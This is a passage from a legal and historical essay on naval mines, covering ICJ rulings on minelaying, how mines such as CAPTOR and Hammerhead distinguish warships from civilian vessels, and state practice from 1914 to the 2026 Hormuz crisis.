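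Most governments agree that peacetime law generally forbids armed mines in international waters, but the Chatham House group recorded disagreement over the American exception for self-defence. Some states also reject controlled mines there. The United States considers controlled mines no hazard to navigation and so sees no need to announce them. That argument depends on the control working and on nobody sending the arming order in haste.

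According to Letts, laying mines in another state's territorial sea without its consent is, on the face of it, a use of force that the UN Charter forbids, and merely threatening to do so may also breach the Charter. He cites the lawyer John Norton Moore, who compared secret minelaying with firing shore guns at passing warships. On this comparison, laying the mine is the hostile act, even though the explosion may come much later.

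### Corfu Channel: knowing and not warning

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has ruled in three cases that were partly about naval mines. Its first judgment on the merits of any dispute concerned the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. On 22 October 1946 a British squadron sailed north through the Albanian part of the channel, which the Royal Navy had swept and considered safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 45 men. On 12 and 13 November the British swept the channel without Albania's permission and found 22 moored contact mines (*Naval mines*).

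Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines or had colluded with Yugoslavia, whose ships Britain accused of laying them. The judges found neither claim proved, and nobody has established who laid the mines. In April 1949 the court nevertheless held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines.

The court reached that finding by inference. The judges reasoned that a state's control of its waters neither proves by itself that the state knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But that control makes it hard for the injured state to get direct evidence, so a court may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and objected to ships that entered without permission. Court-appointed naval experts visited the coast and concluded that Albanian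 lookouts would have noticed the minelaying in normal conditions.

Albania had a duty to warn ships because it knew about the mines. It was not a party to Hague VIII, and the court did not rely on the convention because it considered it applicable in wartime. The court instead based the duty on "certain general and well-recognized principles", in a passage that Chatham House and Plotnikov both quote. These were elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania could have signalled to the ships as they approached. Because it did not try, it was responsible for the deaths and the damage.

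The court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing the channel without consent. San Remo rule 92, which covers neutrals that clear mines in wartime, should therefore not be read as giving them a right to enter another state's territorial sea in peacetime. The court later set Albania's compensation to Britain at about £844,000. Albania refused to pay, and the two countries settled only in 1992.

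### Nicaragua: secret mining

In early 1984 mines exploded in and near the Nicaraguan ports of Corinto, El Bluff and Puerto Sandino. Nicaragua told the International Court of Justice that the mines had damaged or destroyed twelve vessels, killed two people and wounded fourteen. The contras, armed groups fighting the Nicaraguan government with American support, publicly claimed responsibility for the mining. Edgar Chamorro, one of their former leaders, said in an affidavit that the CIA had handed him the announcement to read out.

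The United States took no part in the merits stage of the case, so the judges had to establish the facts without its evidence. They found that the American president had authorised a government agency to mine the ports, and that people paid by the agency had laid the mines under the supervision of American agents. They also found that the United States had issued no public and official warning to shipping before or after the mines were laid.

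In its 1986 judgment, the court treated laying the mines and failing to disclose their location as separate wrongs. Laying them breached the customary rules against using force, intervening in another state's affairs and violating its sovereignty, and it interrupted peaceful maritime commerce. Failing to disclose their location also breached customary law. The judges voted 14 to 1 for this second finding, and the majority included the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, who dissented on most of the case.

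The court's reasoning was broader than in 1949. For jurisdictional reasons it had to decide most of the case on customary law, and it applied principles from the law of war even though the two states were not formally at war. It said that a state breaches the humanitarian principles behind Hague VIII if it lays mines without any warning in waters where other states' ships have rights of access or passage. This seems to conflict with San Remo rule 83, which requires no warning for mines that can detonate only against military targets. But the court referred to states that disregard the security of peaceful shipping, so a navy could argue that such mines do not threaten peaceful shipping. No court has tested that argument.

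The judges ordered the United States to pay compensation, but Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, before they had fixed an amount.

### Oil Platforms: whose mine was it?

Iran and Iraq both mined the Persian Gulf during their war, as Chatham House notes. In 1987 the United States put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escorted them. On 24 July one of them, the *Bridgeton*, became the fifth tanker to hit a mine in the Gulf. The *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker on charter to American interests, hit another near Fujairah on 10 August. In September, American forces saw the Iranian vessel *Iran Ajr* laying mines, attacked it and found more mines on board. Iran said the ship was only transporting mines.

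On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain. Four days later the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. It had attacked other Iranian platforms the previous October, after a missile hit a tanker. Iran sued the United States under their 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States mainly argued self-defence, which requires a prior armed attack, so it had to prove that the attack came from Iran.

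The main evidence that Iran mined the *Roberts* was a group of moored mines that the Americans found in the same area. Their serial numbers matched the series found on the *Iran Ajr*. In its 2003 judgment, the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The judges did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, but held that the United States had not shown that Iran mined this one. They also rejected Iran's claim for compensation because they found that the attacks had not interfered with the trade that the treaty protected.

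Circumstantial evidence had been enough against Albania, but it was easier to use there because the mines lay close to a coast that one government watched, and Britain only had to show that this government knew about them. In the Gulf, two states were mining open water, and the court had to consider who laid one particular mine. The United States was also trying to justify a military response, for which a court might reasonably demand more proof. Still, the court never said how much proof it required, and Judge Thomas Buergenthal criticized this in a separate opinion.

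Another passage makes responsibility harder to establish for any weapon that waits for its target. The judges saw no evidence that the *Iran Ajr*'s minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States, or that whoever laid the *Bridgeton* mine had meant to harm American ships. A minelayer seldom means to hit one particular ship. If an armed attack requires that intention, a state could mine a busy sea lane and deny having attacked anyone. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected in 2004 that international law contains no such requirement. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his objection is strong, at least for mines that a state lays where foreign ships are bound to pass.

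### Responsibility for a weapon left behind

In Corfu Channel and Nicaragua, the court found the breach in laying mines or failing to warn of them, which happened before any ship was hit. The judges did not have to decide who chose the *Volage* as a target, because nobody did. An explosion often reveals the breach and shows how much harm it caused, but a state that fails to warn peaceful ships of a live minefield is in breach from the day they first sail into danger.

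When a state lays mines unlawfully and they harm innocent shipping, it is responsible under international law, according to Chatham House. The injured state can go to court if the minelaying state has accepted jurisdiction, or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender comply. If the harm is grave enough, it may have a right to use force in self-defence. These remedies all require an unlawful act. If a belligerent lays mines in a permitted place, gives notice and leaves a safe route, and a neutral ferry strays into the field and sinks, the ferry's owners may have no claim. The same might be true if a lawful mine misidentifies the ferry from its engines. A rule of strict liability, under which the minelayer pays for every civilian ship its mines harm regardless of fault, would cover these cases, but neither Hague VIII nor the San Remo Manual contains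 one.

Commanders are held responsible in fewer cases than states are. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, an officer generally commits a war crime against civilian shipping only by intentionally attacking civilian ships or by launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who chose a lawful area, set a tested mine carefully and reported its position would almost certainly have committed no crime if the mine sank the wrong ship, although the state might still owe compensation.

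San Remo rule 46 places the duty of precaution on everyone who plans, decides upon or carries out an attack. For a mine, that includes the staff officers who choose the area, those who withhold notice of it, and the crew that lays it. The rule also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who learns a week after laying that ferries have started using the channel cannot recall an armed mine, but can still broadcast a warning and send minesweepers. Doing neither, despite knowing the danger, would be a new decision for which the commander could be held responsible.

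## Telling warships from merchant ships: influence mines and encapsulated torpedoes

A warning protects only the ships whose masters hear it and can take another route. If a ship that is not a lawful target comes within range of an armed mine, whether the mine detonates depends on its trigger. Hague VIII and the rules on notice and safe routes don't cover which ships a trigger may respond to, so that question falls under the general duty of distinction.

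### What distinction requires of a sensor

In a study of autonomous weapons, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, separates the law on weapons from the law on using them. A weapon that is lawful in itself can still be used unlawfully, for example if the attacker does not aim at a specific target. The duty of precaution includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

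These duties bind people, so the officer who lays a mine is responsible for distinction and must arrange for the mine to explode under lawful targets. The law might describe such a target as an enemy warship whose crew has not surrendered. A mine's sensors pick up signals that reveal a good deal about a ship's size and machinery, and so about what it was built for. The signals reveal much less about which state owns the ship, and nothing about what it is carrying or whether its crew has surrendered.

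### Closing the water or narrowing the profile

Navies have tried to keep mines from hitting civilian ships in two ways. They can keep the ships out of the area, or they can narrow the target profile so that the mine ignores those that enter. With contact mines, they rely almost entirely on keeping ships out. This works with even the crudest trigger, and outsiders can check whether the navy gave notice, but it alerts the enemy and closes the water to the minelayer's own ships. The National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001) reported that many in the US Navy disliked mines, partly because their relatively indiscriminate targeting hampered American forces as much as an enemy's. So a navy has selfish reasons to want a mine that can tell ships apart.

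The Council described a detection device, the Mk 71, for the Quickstrike family of American bottom mines. Technicians could have programmed it to respond to quiet diesel-electric submarines, small submarines, fast patrol boats and hovercraft, though in 2001 the Navy had no money to buy it. The choice of targets matters because few civilian vessels resemble a diesel-electric submarine, while a fast patrol boat may share its engines and hull form with a police launch or a crew boat serving an oil platform.

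How good a target profile has to be depends on the traffic. The American naval lawyer Robertson made this point about long-range anti-ship missiles in *Modern Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea*, at the end of the Cold War. Such a missile flies to the target's area, where its own seeker picks out a ship. Robertson thought this entirely legitimate where few ships other than lawful targets were likely to be present. The risk of error was high in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, where neutral warships and merchant ships mingled with those of the two sides. The US Navy's handbook of the time allowed these missiles only if their sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, were good enough to ensure effective discrimination.

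Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Using such a weapon to watch a lane shared by merchant ships and enemy warships would be unlawful unless the weapon can direct its attacks only at military objectives. The same weapon might be lawful in a remote area that only warships have reason to enter.

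### CAPTOR, the mine that launched a torpedo

The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is probably the closest thing to an armed undersea drone that any navy has openly described. It waited underwater, out of contact with its users, classified passing vessels by sonar and launched a torpedo at the one it selected. The US Navy first deployed it in 1979, according to *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page kept by the association of the American patrol squadron VP-4. By 2001 the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock, the National Research Council reported, and the US Navy (2025) no longer lists CAPTOR among its mines.

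It was meant to stop Soviet nuclear submarines. Aircraft or submarines were to lay the mines in barriers, mainly in allied and international waters. The Council lists it for use in water 150 to 600 feet deep, but other descriptions, including one in the same chapter, call it a deep-water mine.

The working sequence is public in outline. Sondheimer (1974), in *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, a US Navy patent filed in 1972, describes a weapon of this kind, and later accounts of CAPTOR broadly match it:

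1. Soon after the weapon enters the water, the anchor separates from the capsule and sinks. Pressure-operated devices let out the line in steps until the capsule floats upright at a preset depth.
2. After a delay, a timer switches on the power supply for the sensors.
3. A passive sonar picks up sound from all directions. A filter weakens random sea noise and noise from the surface, and lets through the frequencies of man-made submerged objects.
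4. If the sound could be a target, the weapon switches on an active sonar, which sends out pulses. Its beam is shaped to favour submerged objects over surface ships.
5. The electronics check the echo for size and range. If it passes, the capsule opens and the torpedo starts its own search.

CAPTOR's Mk 46 torpedo could run about 8,000 yards at 28 knots or more, according to the VP-4 Association. That run would take at most about eight and a half minutes. A single CAPTOR could therefore threaten a circle of about 50 square nautical miles, far more than a contact mine, which threatens only the water it floats in.

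CAPTOR distinguished submerged vessels from surface vessels, and enemy submarines from other submarines. To keep the torpedo away from surface ships, the designers also "gated" it, in Robertson's word, so that it could not leave preset depths. CAPTOR used recorded sound to tell submarines apart. According to the weapons database Military Periscope, the capsule contained a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. According to the VP-4 Association's page, the mine ignored the signatures of friendly submarines.

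The depth limit is much more reliable than the signature library. Freighters cannot submerge, so the depth limit works even if the navy has poor recordings of them or a freighter has changed its propeller since it was recorded. The signature library depends on what the navy knew when it laid the mine because, as UNIDIR notes of tethered torpedoes, nobody updates the signatures after deployment. A submarine commissioned or refitted later may not match any signature in the library.

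The depth limit was also the main protection for civilians. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, a study of the ethics of armed naval robots, point out that few civilian submarines have the tonnage or sound of a military one. Those few work mostly around oil rigs and undersea cables. Almost everything large and submerged is therefore a warship, and so a military objective by nature if it belongs to the enemy. The Red Cross has since proposed limiting all autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

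This advantage shrinks if a navy widens the profile. The National Research Council's list of possible submarine targets includes midget submarines and uncrewed underwater vehicles. Companies use many uncrewed vehicles to inspect pipelines and survey the seabed, and UNIDIR warned in 2015 that growing numbers of civilian and military craft would make the underwater environment more crowded. A minimum target size protects small civilian vehicles, but a navy that wants to sink enemy drones would have to lower it.

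### The successor and the foreign counterparts

In 2021 the US Navy hired General Dynamics to build prototypes of a replacement called Hammerhead. According to Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, it uses the newer Mk 54 lightweight torpedo, modified for underwater launch, against submarines. In 2025 the Navy described Hammerhead as a moored weapon, still in development, that detects passing submarines and launches its torpedo at them. The description does not mention a person approving the launch.

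Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026) reports a further $21.5 million in contract options in March 2026. The Navy has also ordered 188 more units, with support equipment, for $229.7 million, and the work should finish by October 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. That is roughly $1.2 million per unit, including support equipment. The same article credits Hammerhead with modern sensors, machine autonomy and communications that CAPTOR lacked, but does not explain what the communications are for. They might let a crew switch the weapon off, or only let it report a contact.

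The Navy also wants uncrewed underwater vehicles to lay Hammerhead, according to Defense Daily's *General Dynamics Wins Hammerhead Prototype Mine Contract*. A drone would place a capsule that later launches a torpedo on its own. People would still choose where to lay the capsule and set the target profile before the drone left.

The public evidence on other countries is thinner. An undated US Navy training slide, reproduced as FAS's *Propelled Warhead*, lists Russia and other former Soviet states as the leading makers of mines with moving warheads, followed by China, Sweden and Japan. The category includes torpedo mines and rocket-propelled mines that rise from the seabed. Marine Technology News reports that China may hold both types. Neither source explains how these weapons select targets. If a Russian or Chinese mine of this kind is set for surface ships, the depth limit that made CAPTOR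 comparatively safe for merchant traffic doesn't apply to it.

### Mine, torpedo or both

Robertson wrote the fullest early legal analysis of CAPTOR. He concluded that it was partly a mine and partly a torpedo, so he tested it against the specific rules for each, and then against the general ban on indiscriminate weapons.

Robertson found that the mine rules in Hague VIII did not apply to CAPTOR because they cover only automatic contact mines. The torpedo rule did apply, but it caused no difficulty because American torpedoes sink and become harmless at the end of their run. On the general ban on indiscriminate weapons, Robertson conceded that nobody controls a CAPTOR once it has been laid, but he concluded that its signature recognition and depth gate kept its effects from being indiscriminate. That conclusion holds only if the sensors perform as intended. It also concerns only the weapon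 itself, so it would not excuse a navy that laid CAPTORs where neutral submarines were likely to pass.

The American handbook of the time did not mention CAPTOR in its sections on mines or torpedoes. It said that technology had produced weapons the 1907 delegates had not foreseen, but still instructed commanders to use the principles of Hague VIII as a guide.

Nasu and Letts cite CAPTOR as evidence that the old differences between mines and torpedoes have lost much of their legal importance. The San Remo Manual's commentary defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water, on the seabed or beneath it to damage or sink ships or keep them away. A moored CAPTOR fits that definition until the torpedo leaves the capsule. The manual's mine rules would therefore apply before launch, including the duties to record the weapon's position, neutralize it if it comes loose and clear it after the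 war. Rule 79 on torpedoes would apply from launch onward. The patent's eleven claims describe an arming mechanism but nothing that disarms a drifting capsule, although a production CAPTOR may have had such a device.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply throughout. The difficulty arises between the mine rules and the torpedo rules, when the electronics classify an echo as a target and open the capsule. On a submarine, the captain decides whether to fire at this stage. No treaty rule addresses a mine that selects its own target and then pursues it.

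No state appears to have protested against CAPTOR. UNIDIR observed in 2015 that the deployment of such weapons had not raised concerns about human control, and wondered whether their limited mobility was one reason. Another reason is that the US Navy had done no significant mining since 1972, seven years before CAPTOR entered service, so no government had a sunken submarine to complain about. Other navies were also making similar weapons. Robertson also quotes the lawyer Antonio Cassese, who observed that states have refrained from outlawing any means of destruction that proved really effective. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that states regard such weapons as lawful in every use, but it does show that a mine that selected its own submarine target was not, by itself, enough to provoke a legal dispute.

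### Vessels that fit the profile but are not lawful targets

Neutral submarines are the hardest case for CAPTOR. A navy can record its own submarines, ask its allies for recordings of theirs, and keep both away from the barrier. Neutrals have no reason to share recordings, and a submarine on patrol tries not to be found. Sparrow and Lucas say that a weapon must identify a warship's nationality, which may be easy if the enemy's vessels have a distinctive profile. But countries export submarines, so several navies can operate the same design. Greece, Turkey and South Korea all operate German-designed Type 209 boats, and from 1988 to 1991 India leased a Soviet nuclear submarine. A CAPTOR that identified submarines by class could have mistaken it for a Soviet one.

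Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a robot might attack only vessels that are firing, but admit that this would make it much less useful. A weapon meant to ambush submarines in transit would lose nearly all its usefulness under that restriction. The realistic way to protect neutral submarines is the older one of limiting the area and telling their governments about it. A CAPTOR barrier would therefore not safely qualify for San Remo rule 83's exemption from notice.

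Because of the depth limit, CAPTOR posed little danger to a merchant ship that sounded like a warship, but an influence mine set for surface warships poses much more. Navies sometimes fit commercial diesel engines to patrol ships and supply vessels, and a ship's noise also changes with its speed, load and state of repair. Each test the minelayer adds to the profile spares more merchant ships but also lets more warships through.

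No current technology lets a mine detect when a merchant ship has become a military objective by carrying enemy troops. Sparrow and Lucas think autonomous weapons are poorly suited to judging what a merchant ship is carrying or doing. A mine can therefore only target all merchant ships or none, and the principle of distinction requires it to target none.

A warship carrying wounded sailors is still a military objective, and a submarine captain could lawfully fire at it. Hospital ships are immune from attack, and the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires states to notify the enemy of them at least ten days before using them. The notice must give each ship's tonnage, length and number of masts and funnels. These details help a lookout identify the ship by sight, but they are much less useful for a mine that detects ships by sound. To program a mine to spare a particular hospital ship, a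 navy would need a recording of the ship's sound.

A warship can also be too badly damaged to fight or signal. Sparrow and Lucas argue that such a ship is not necessarily a legitimate target, at least morally, and that a person can sometimes recognise this from the circumstances. A passive mine may happen to ignore the ship if its engines have stopped, but might respond to a tug towing it home.

The two kinds of weapon differ more sharply when a target surrenders. A surface ship that lowers its flag makes the same noise as before, so an influence mine will still explode under it. Submarines normally have to surface to surrender. In May 1945 the Allies ordered German submarines at sea to surface, report their positions and fly a black or blue flag. A submarine that surfaced to surrender would have left CAPTOR's target class, and the torpedo's depth gate should have kept the torpedo from attacking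 it. There is no sign that the designers had surrender in mind, and a crew that had agreed to surrender but was still submerged would have had no protection.

Sparrow and Lucas write that if a ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. They say the same of an autonomous weapon, provided that the officer who deployed it did not know that the intended targets had surrendered. They add that a delay of days rather than hours might weaken the conviction that the weapon is discriminating enough to be ethical. Mines have always involved such delays, so the same doubt applies to them. Sparrow and Lucas also mention a "surrender beacon" that warships might carry to signal any robot nearby, but a mine already on the seabed could not respond to it unless its makers had designed it to.

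### How much checking before launch

CAPTOR's active sonar is relevant to the duty to verify targets. Submarine captains use active sonar sparingly because a pulse reveals the sender's presence. In the patent's design, the weapon sends pulses once its passive sonar has found a possible target, giving up concealment at the last moment to examine the target more closely. This also helps the torpedo hit, so it does not prove that the designers were concerned with the law.

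Sparrow and Lucas argue more broadly from the absence of a crew. The law requires feasible precautions, and danger to sailors can make a precaution infeasible. An uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard to endanger, so it might be legally required to use active sonar, release sensor buoys or even surface to identify a target. They also give the counterargument that losing the weapon could endanger friendly forces that depend on it, and that a precaution is hardly feasible if it usually destroys the weapon. CAPTOR supports a modest version of their argument. By the 1970s, engineers had designed this moored weapon to send out pulses before launching, so a navy would have difficulty arguing that doing so is never feasible.

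### What is known about error rates

No public figure exists for how often CAPTOR would have launched at the wrong vessel. The available accounts describe what its designers intended. Sparrow and Lucas noted in 2016 that CAPTOR and similar weapons had caused no civilian casualties. That is reassuring about accidents in storage and training, but it is little evidence of performance in war, because there is no record of CAPTOR encountering a real target.

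Public criticism of American testing gives some reason for caution. *Test Resources* (1986), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the Navy's resources for testing its main anti-submarine weapons did not fully represent Soviet submarines or the oceans where they operated. Its fixed test ranges offered little environmental variety. The published summary does not name CAPTOR, but the finding matters for any weapon that classifies by sound, because temperature, salinity and the shape of the seabed all change how a vessel sounds at a distance. In 2001 the National Research Council reported long-standing disputes about whether the Navy was measuring minefield effectiveness correctly.

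Effectiveness and discrimination are also measured differently. A navy judges whether its barrier works by counting the enemy submarines that get through. Distinction depends on how often the weapon treats a vessel it should ignore as a target, so a minefield could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Navies could measure false alarms from merchant ships fairly cheaply by laying the sensors without a warhead in a busy channel and recording the ships that pass and any launch signals. If 300 ships passed without setting off a launch signal, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. False alarms from neutral submarines are much harder to measure, because few of them will pass a test site and their navies will not say when they do. If any navy has run such trials on its mines, it has not published the results.

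## How far states have kept the rules, from 1914 to the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Without published error rates, the best public evidence about these weapons comes from the wars in which states used them. Those wars also show which rules governments kept when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

### The North Sea, 1914–1918

On 5 August 1914, Britain's first full day at war with Germany, the German steamer *Königin Luise* laid mines off the Suffolk coast. The cruiser *Amphion* hit one the next morning and sank, killing about 150 men. Germany had not announced the minefield. By the end of August its mines had also sunk Danish and Norwegian merchant ships and British fishing boats. Hague VIII did not formally bind either side, but both governments argued as though it did.

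Britain protested, and in October it announced its own minefield. Late that month a German liner mined the waters north of Ireland, and within five days the field had sunk a British merchant ship and the battleship *Audacious*. On 2 November the Admiralty declared the whole North Sea a military area. It told neutral ships to come through the Strait of Dover, where the Royal Navy would show them a safe route and could search them for goods bound for Germany. The minefields therefore helped Britain control neutral trade even when no ship hit a mine.

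In February 1915 the United States, still neutral, proposed a compromise under which both sides would give up floating mines, lay anchored mines in the open sea only to defend harbours, and build every anchored mine to become harmless if it broke loose. Germany accepted the terms on construction but would not give up laying anchored mines for attack. Britain did not take up the offer, replying that its mines were anchored and became harmless when adrift. Thousands of mines nevertheless washed up on Dutch beaches during the war, most of them British. Those mines may have been harmless by the time they came ashore, but British officers themselves thought poorly of their early models.

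By 1918 the Allies were mining the open sea on a scale nobody had proposed in 1907. Between June and October, American and British ships laid the Northern Barrage, a belt of about 70,000 mines that ran roughly 230 miles from Orkney towards Norway, to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. The Allies published its limits, and Norway, under pressure from them, mined the gap along its own coast. The barrage probably sank between four and eight submarines.

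In 1919 the two navies swept it. American crews accounted for fewer than half of the mines their navy had laid; the rest had exploded early, sunk or drifted away. About a dozen American sailors died during the sweeping. An international committee assigned other European minefields to the navies best placed to clear them. Mines had sunk 259 British merchant ships during the war.

### Magnetic mines, 1939–1945

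In November 1939 ships began to sink off eastern England in waters the Royal Navy had swept for mines. One was the Dutch liner *Simon Bolivar*, on which more than 80 people died. On 21 November Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that German mines had sunk more than ten ships in three days, six of them neutral. He accused Germany of breaking the Hague convention by giving no notice of the mines.

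Two days later, naval experts took apart a magnetic seabed mine that a German aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness. On a literal reading, the rules Chamberlain had invoked did not cover it, because it was neither anchored nor a contact mine. The British government did not withdraw the accusation. It seized German exports in reprisal, and from April 1940 it laid magnetic mines of its own. The episode supports the view that governments expected the 1907 rules to cover influence mines, at least when the mines were used against them.

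Two Allied operations show how well states kept the other rules. On 8 April 1940 Britain mined the Vestfjord, in neutral Norway's territorial waters, to stop ships carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. It broadcast the minefield's position and posted ships to warn traffic away, so it followed the rule on notice but openly broke the rule protecting neutral waters. In 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 influence mines in Japanese ports and straits, sinking or damaging some 670 ships. The planners called the campaign Operation Starvation, so trade was almost certainly a main target. Article 2 of Hague VIII did not cover the campaign because the mines were not contact mines.

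Mines sank 534 Allied and neutral merchant ships during the war. The victors again organised the clearance, with a central board in London. The British kept about 27,000 German sailors in service after the surrender to do much of the sweeping in northern Europe. Navies still find mines from both world wars in the Baltic.

### The London Protocol and the Dönitz judgment

Submarines did far more damage to trade than mines did. Axis submarines sank about 2,800 Allied and neutral merchant ships in the Second World War, although states had written a clear rule to prevent this.

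The London Protocol of 1936 repeated a provision of a 1930 naval treaty that required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. The ship's own boats did not count as a place of safety unless land or another vessel was close enough, in the weather at the time, to keep the people in them safe. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted these rules by 1939.

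A submarine could hardly comply with the protocol. It had a small crew and no room for prisoners, and a single hit from a deck gun could destroy it on the surface. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. Germany began the war with orders that broadly followed the protocol, although on the first day a U-boat commander mistook the liner *Athenia* for a warship and torpedoed it, killing more than a hundred people. Germany then gradually loosened the orders, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which submarines would sink ships on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

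At Nuremberg the Allied tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines and later the whole navy. The judges declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, which they thought had become part of the British warning system. But they held that his orders to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the 1936 London Protocol, because the states that agreed it knew both sides had used such zones in the previous war and had made no exception for them.

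Dönitz's lawyer argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous. The tribunal accepted that this might be so, but held that a commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew could not sink the ship and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope". The judges did not base any part of his ten-year sentence on submarine warfare. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Nimitz's written evidence that American submarines had done the same throughout the Pacific war.

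The judgment upheld the rule but punished no one for breaking it, because the winners had done the same. The protocol remains in force, and the San Remo Manual repeats the duty to secure the crew's safety before destroying a captured merchant ship. But the judgment gives later commanders little reason to fear punishment if they break the rule.

The protocol also does not mention mines. Torpedoing a freighter without warning broke it, but a submarine commander who laid a mine in the freighter's path had to follow only the looser mine rules. German planners saw the advantage, and around the start of 1940 Hitler approved attacks without warning in the Bristol Channel on condition that the sinkings could pass for mine strikes.

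### Haiphong, 1972

The American mining of North Vietnam's ports is the clearest case of a navy combining several safeguards. On the morning of 9 May 1972, local time, carrier aircraft dropped 36 mines in the channel to Haiphong while President Nixon announced the operation on television. He gave foreign ships three daylight periods to leave, and an arming delay kept the mines inactive during that time. Nine of the about 36 ships in port left, and the others stayed for months.

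Nixon named two aims, to prevent access to the ports and to stop North Vietnamese naval operations from them. The second aim alone would have passed the "sole object" test in Article 2, though preventing access plainly mattered more. Most of North Vietnam's imports came by sea, many of them on Soviet and Chinese ships.

Over the following months the Americans laid more than 11,000 mines, most of them converted bombs dropped in coastal waters and rivers. There seems to be no record of the Haiphong field sinking a foreign merchant ship. Much less is known about losses of North Vietnamese fishing boats and barges elsewhere. On 4 August 1972 American airmen saw a couple of dozen mines explode within about half a minute with no ship nearby. Navy investigators concluded that a solar storm had disturbed the magnetic field enough to set off their triggers.

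Because most of the timers had worked, American crews set off only one mine when they swept the channels between February and July 1973. Each safeguard also suited the American purpose. Washington wanted the harbour empty, and announcing the mines did more to achieve that than an ambush would have. Killing a Soviet crew could have caused a crisis with Moscow two weeks before a planned summit. A navy that expects to negotiate also has good reason to lay mines that expire.

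### Drifting mines in the Black Sea since 2022

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian authorities said Ukraine had moored about 420 mines off Odesa and neighbouring ports, and that storms had snapped some of the cables. Ukraine denied that the drifting mines were its own. It said Russia had seized several hundred old mines in Crimea in 2014 and was setting some adrift to discredit Ukraine. Britain's defence ministry called the mines' origin unclear and disputed, but judged that they were almost certainly there because of Russian naval activity.

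No one disputes that the mines exist. Turkish and Romanian navy divers destroyed several in their own waters within days, one of them close to the Bosporus. A Romanian minesweeper hit a mine that September. In December 2023 a Greek-owned cargo ship struck one on its way to a Ukrainian port on the Danube, and two of its crew were hurt. Mines have also killed people bathing near Odesa. Türkiye, Romania and Bulgaria agreed in January 2024 to hunt mines together, so coastal states outside the war were paying for part of the clearance while the fighting went on.

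Hague VIII does not formally apply because Russia is not a party, but under either account one side broke the substance of Article 1. If Ukrainian mines broke loose and stayed live, their mooring switches had failed or were missing. If Russia released the mines unanchored, they stayed dangerous for weeks, when the limit is one hour. Neither government claimed a right to do this, and each accused the other.

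Ukraine laid moored minefields to keep a landing force away from Odesa. In July 2022, Russia and Ukraine agreed to let grain ships sail under a deal brokered by Türkiye and the United Nations, and Ukrainian pilots led the ships through gaps in the minefields. The rules on safe routes should work this way, but in this case it took a separate deal.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Iran closed the strait after Israel and the United States attacked the country at the end of February 2026. For the first two weeks, governments disagreed on whether the strait had been mined. According to Insurance Journal's *Iran Has Likely Begun Laying Mines in Hormuz, UK Minister Says* (2026), Britain's defence secretary thought by 12 March that the reports of mine-laying were becoming clearer, President Trump had said "we don't think so", and Iran's deputy foreign minister denied the reports. On the same day,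 The Maritime Executive's *Iranians Commence Mining in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that US officials had confirmed that small boats were laying mines in ones and twos.

In mid-March 2026, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that there were ten Iranian mines in the strait, according to Axios' *How Iran mining the Strait of Hormuz could threaten the world* (2026). Ten days later, US media reported a dozen or more, of two types, the Maham-3 and Maham-7, according to Gulf News' *Iran's Hormuz trap* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Iran expands naval mines in Hormuz Strait* (2026) cited a report that Iran laid more in late April. In June the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, estimated roughly 80 mines along several main routes, according to i24NEWS's *US conducted secret four-month mission to clear Iranian mines* (2026),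 which drew on the Financial Times. Nobody outside Iran has seen a chart of the minefields, and Iran itself may not have one. US officials told reporters that the boats laying the mines worked in the dark without mapping them, and that some mines then drifted, according to Just Security.

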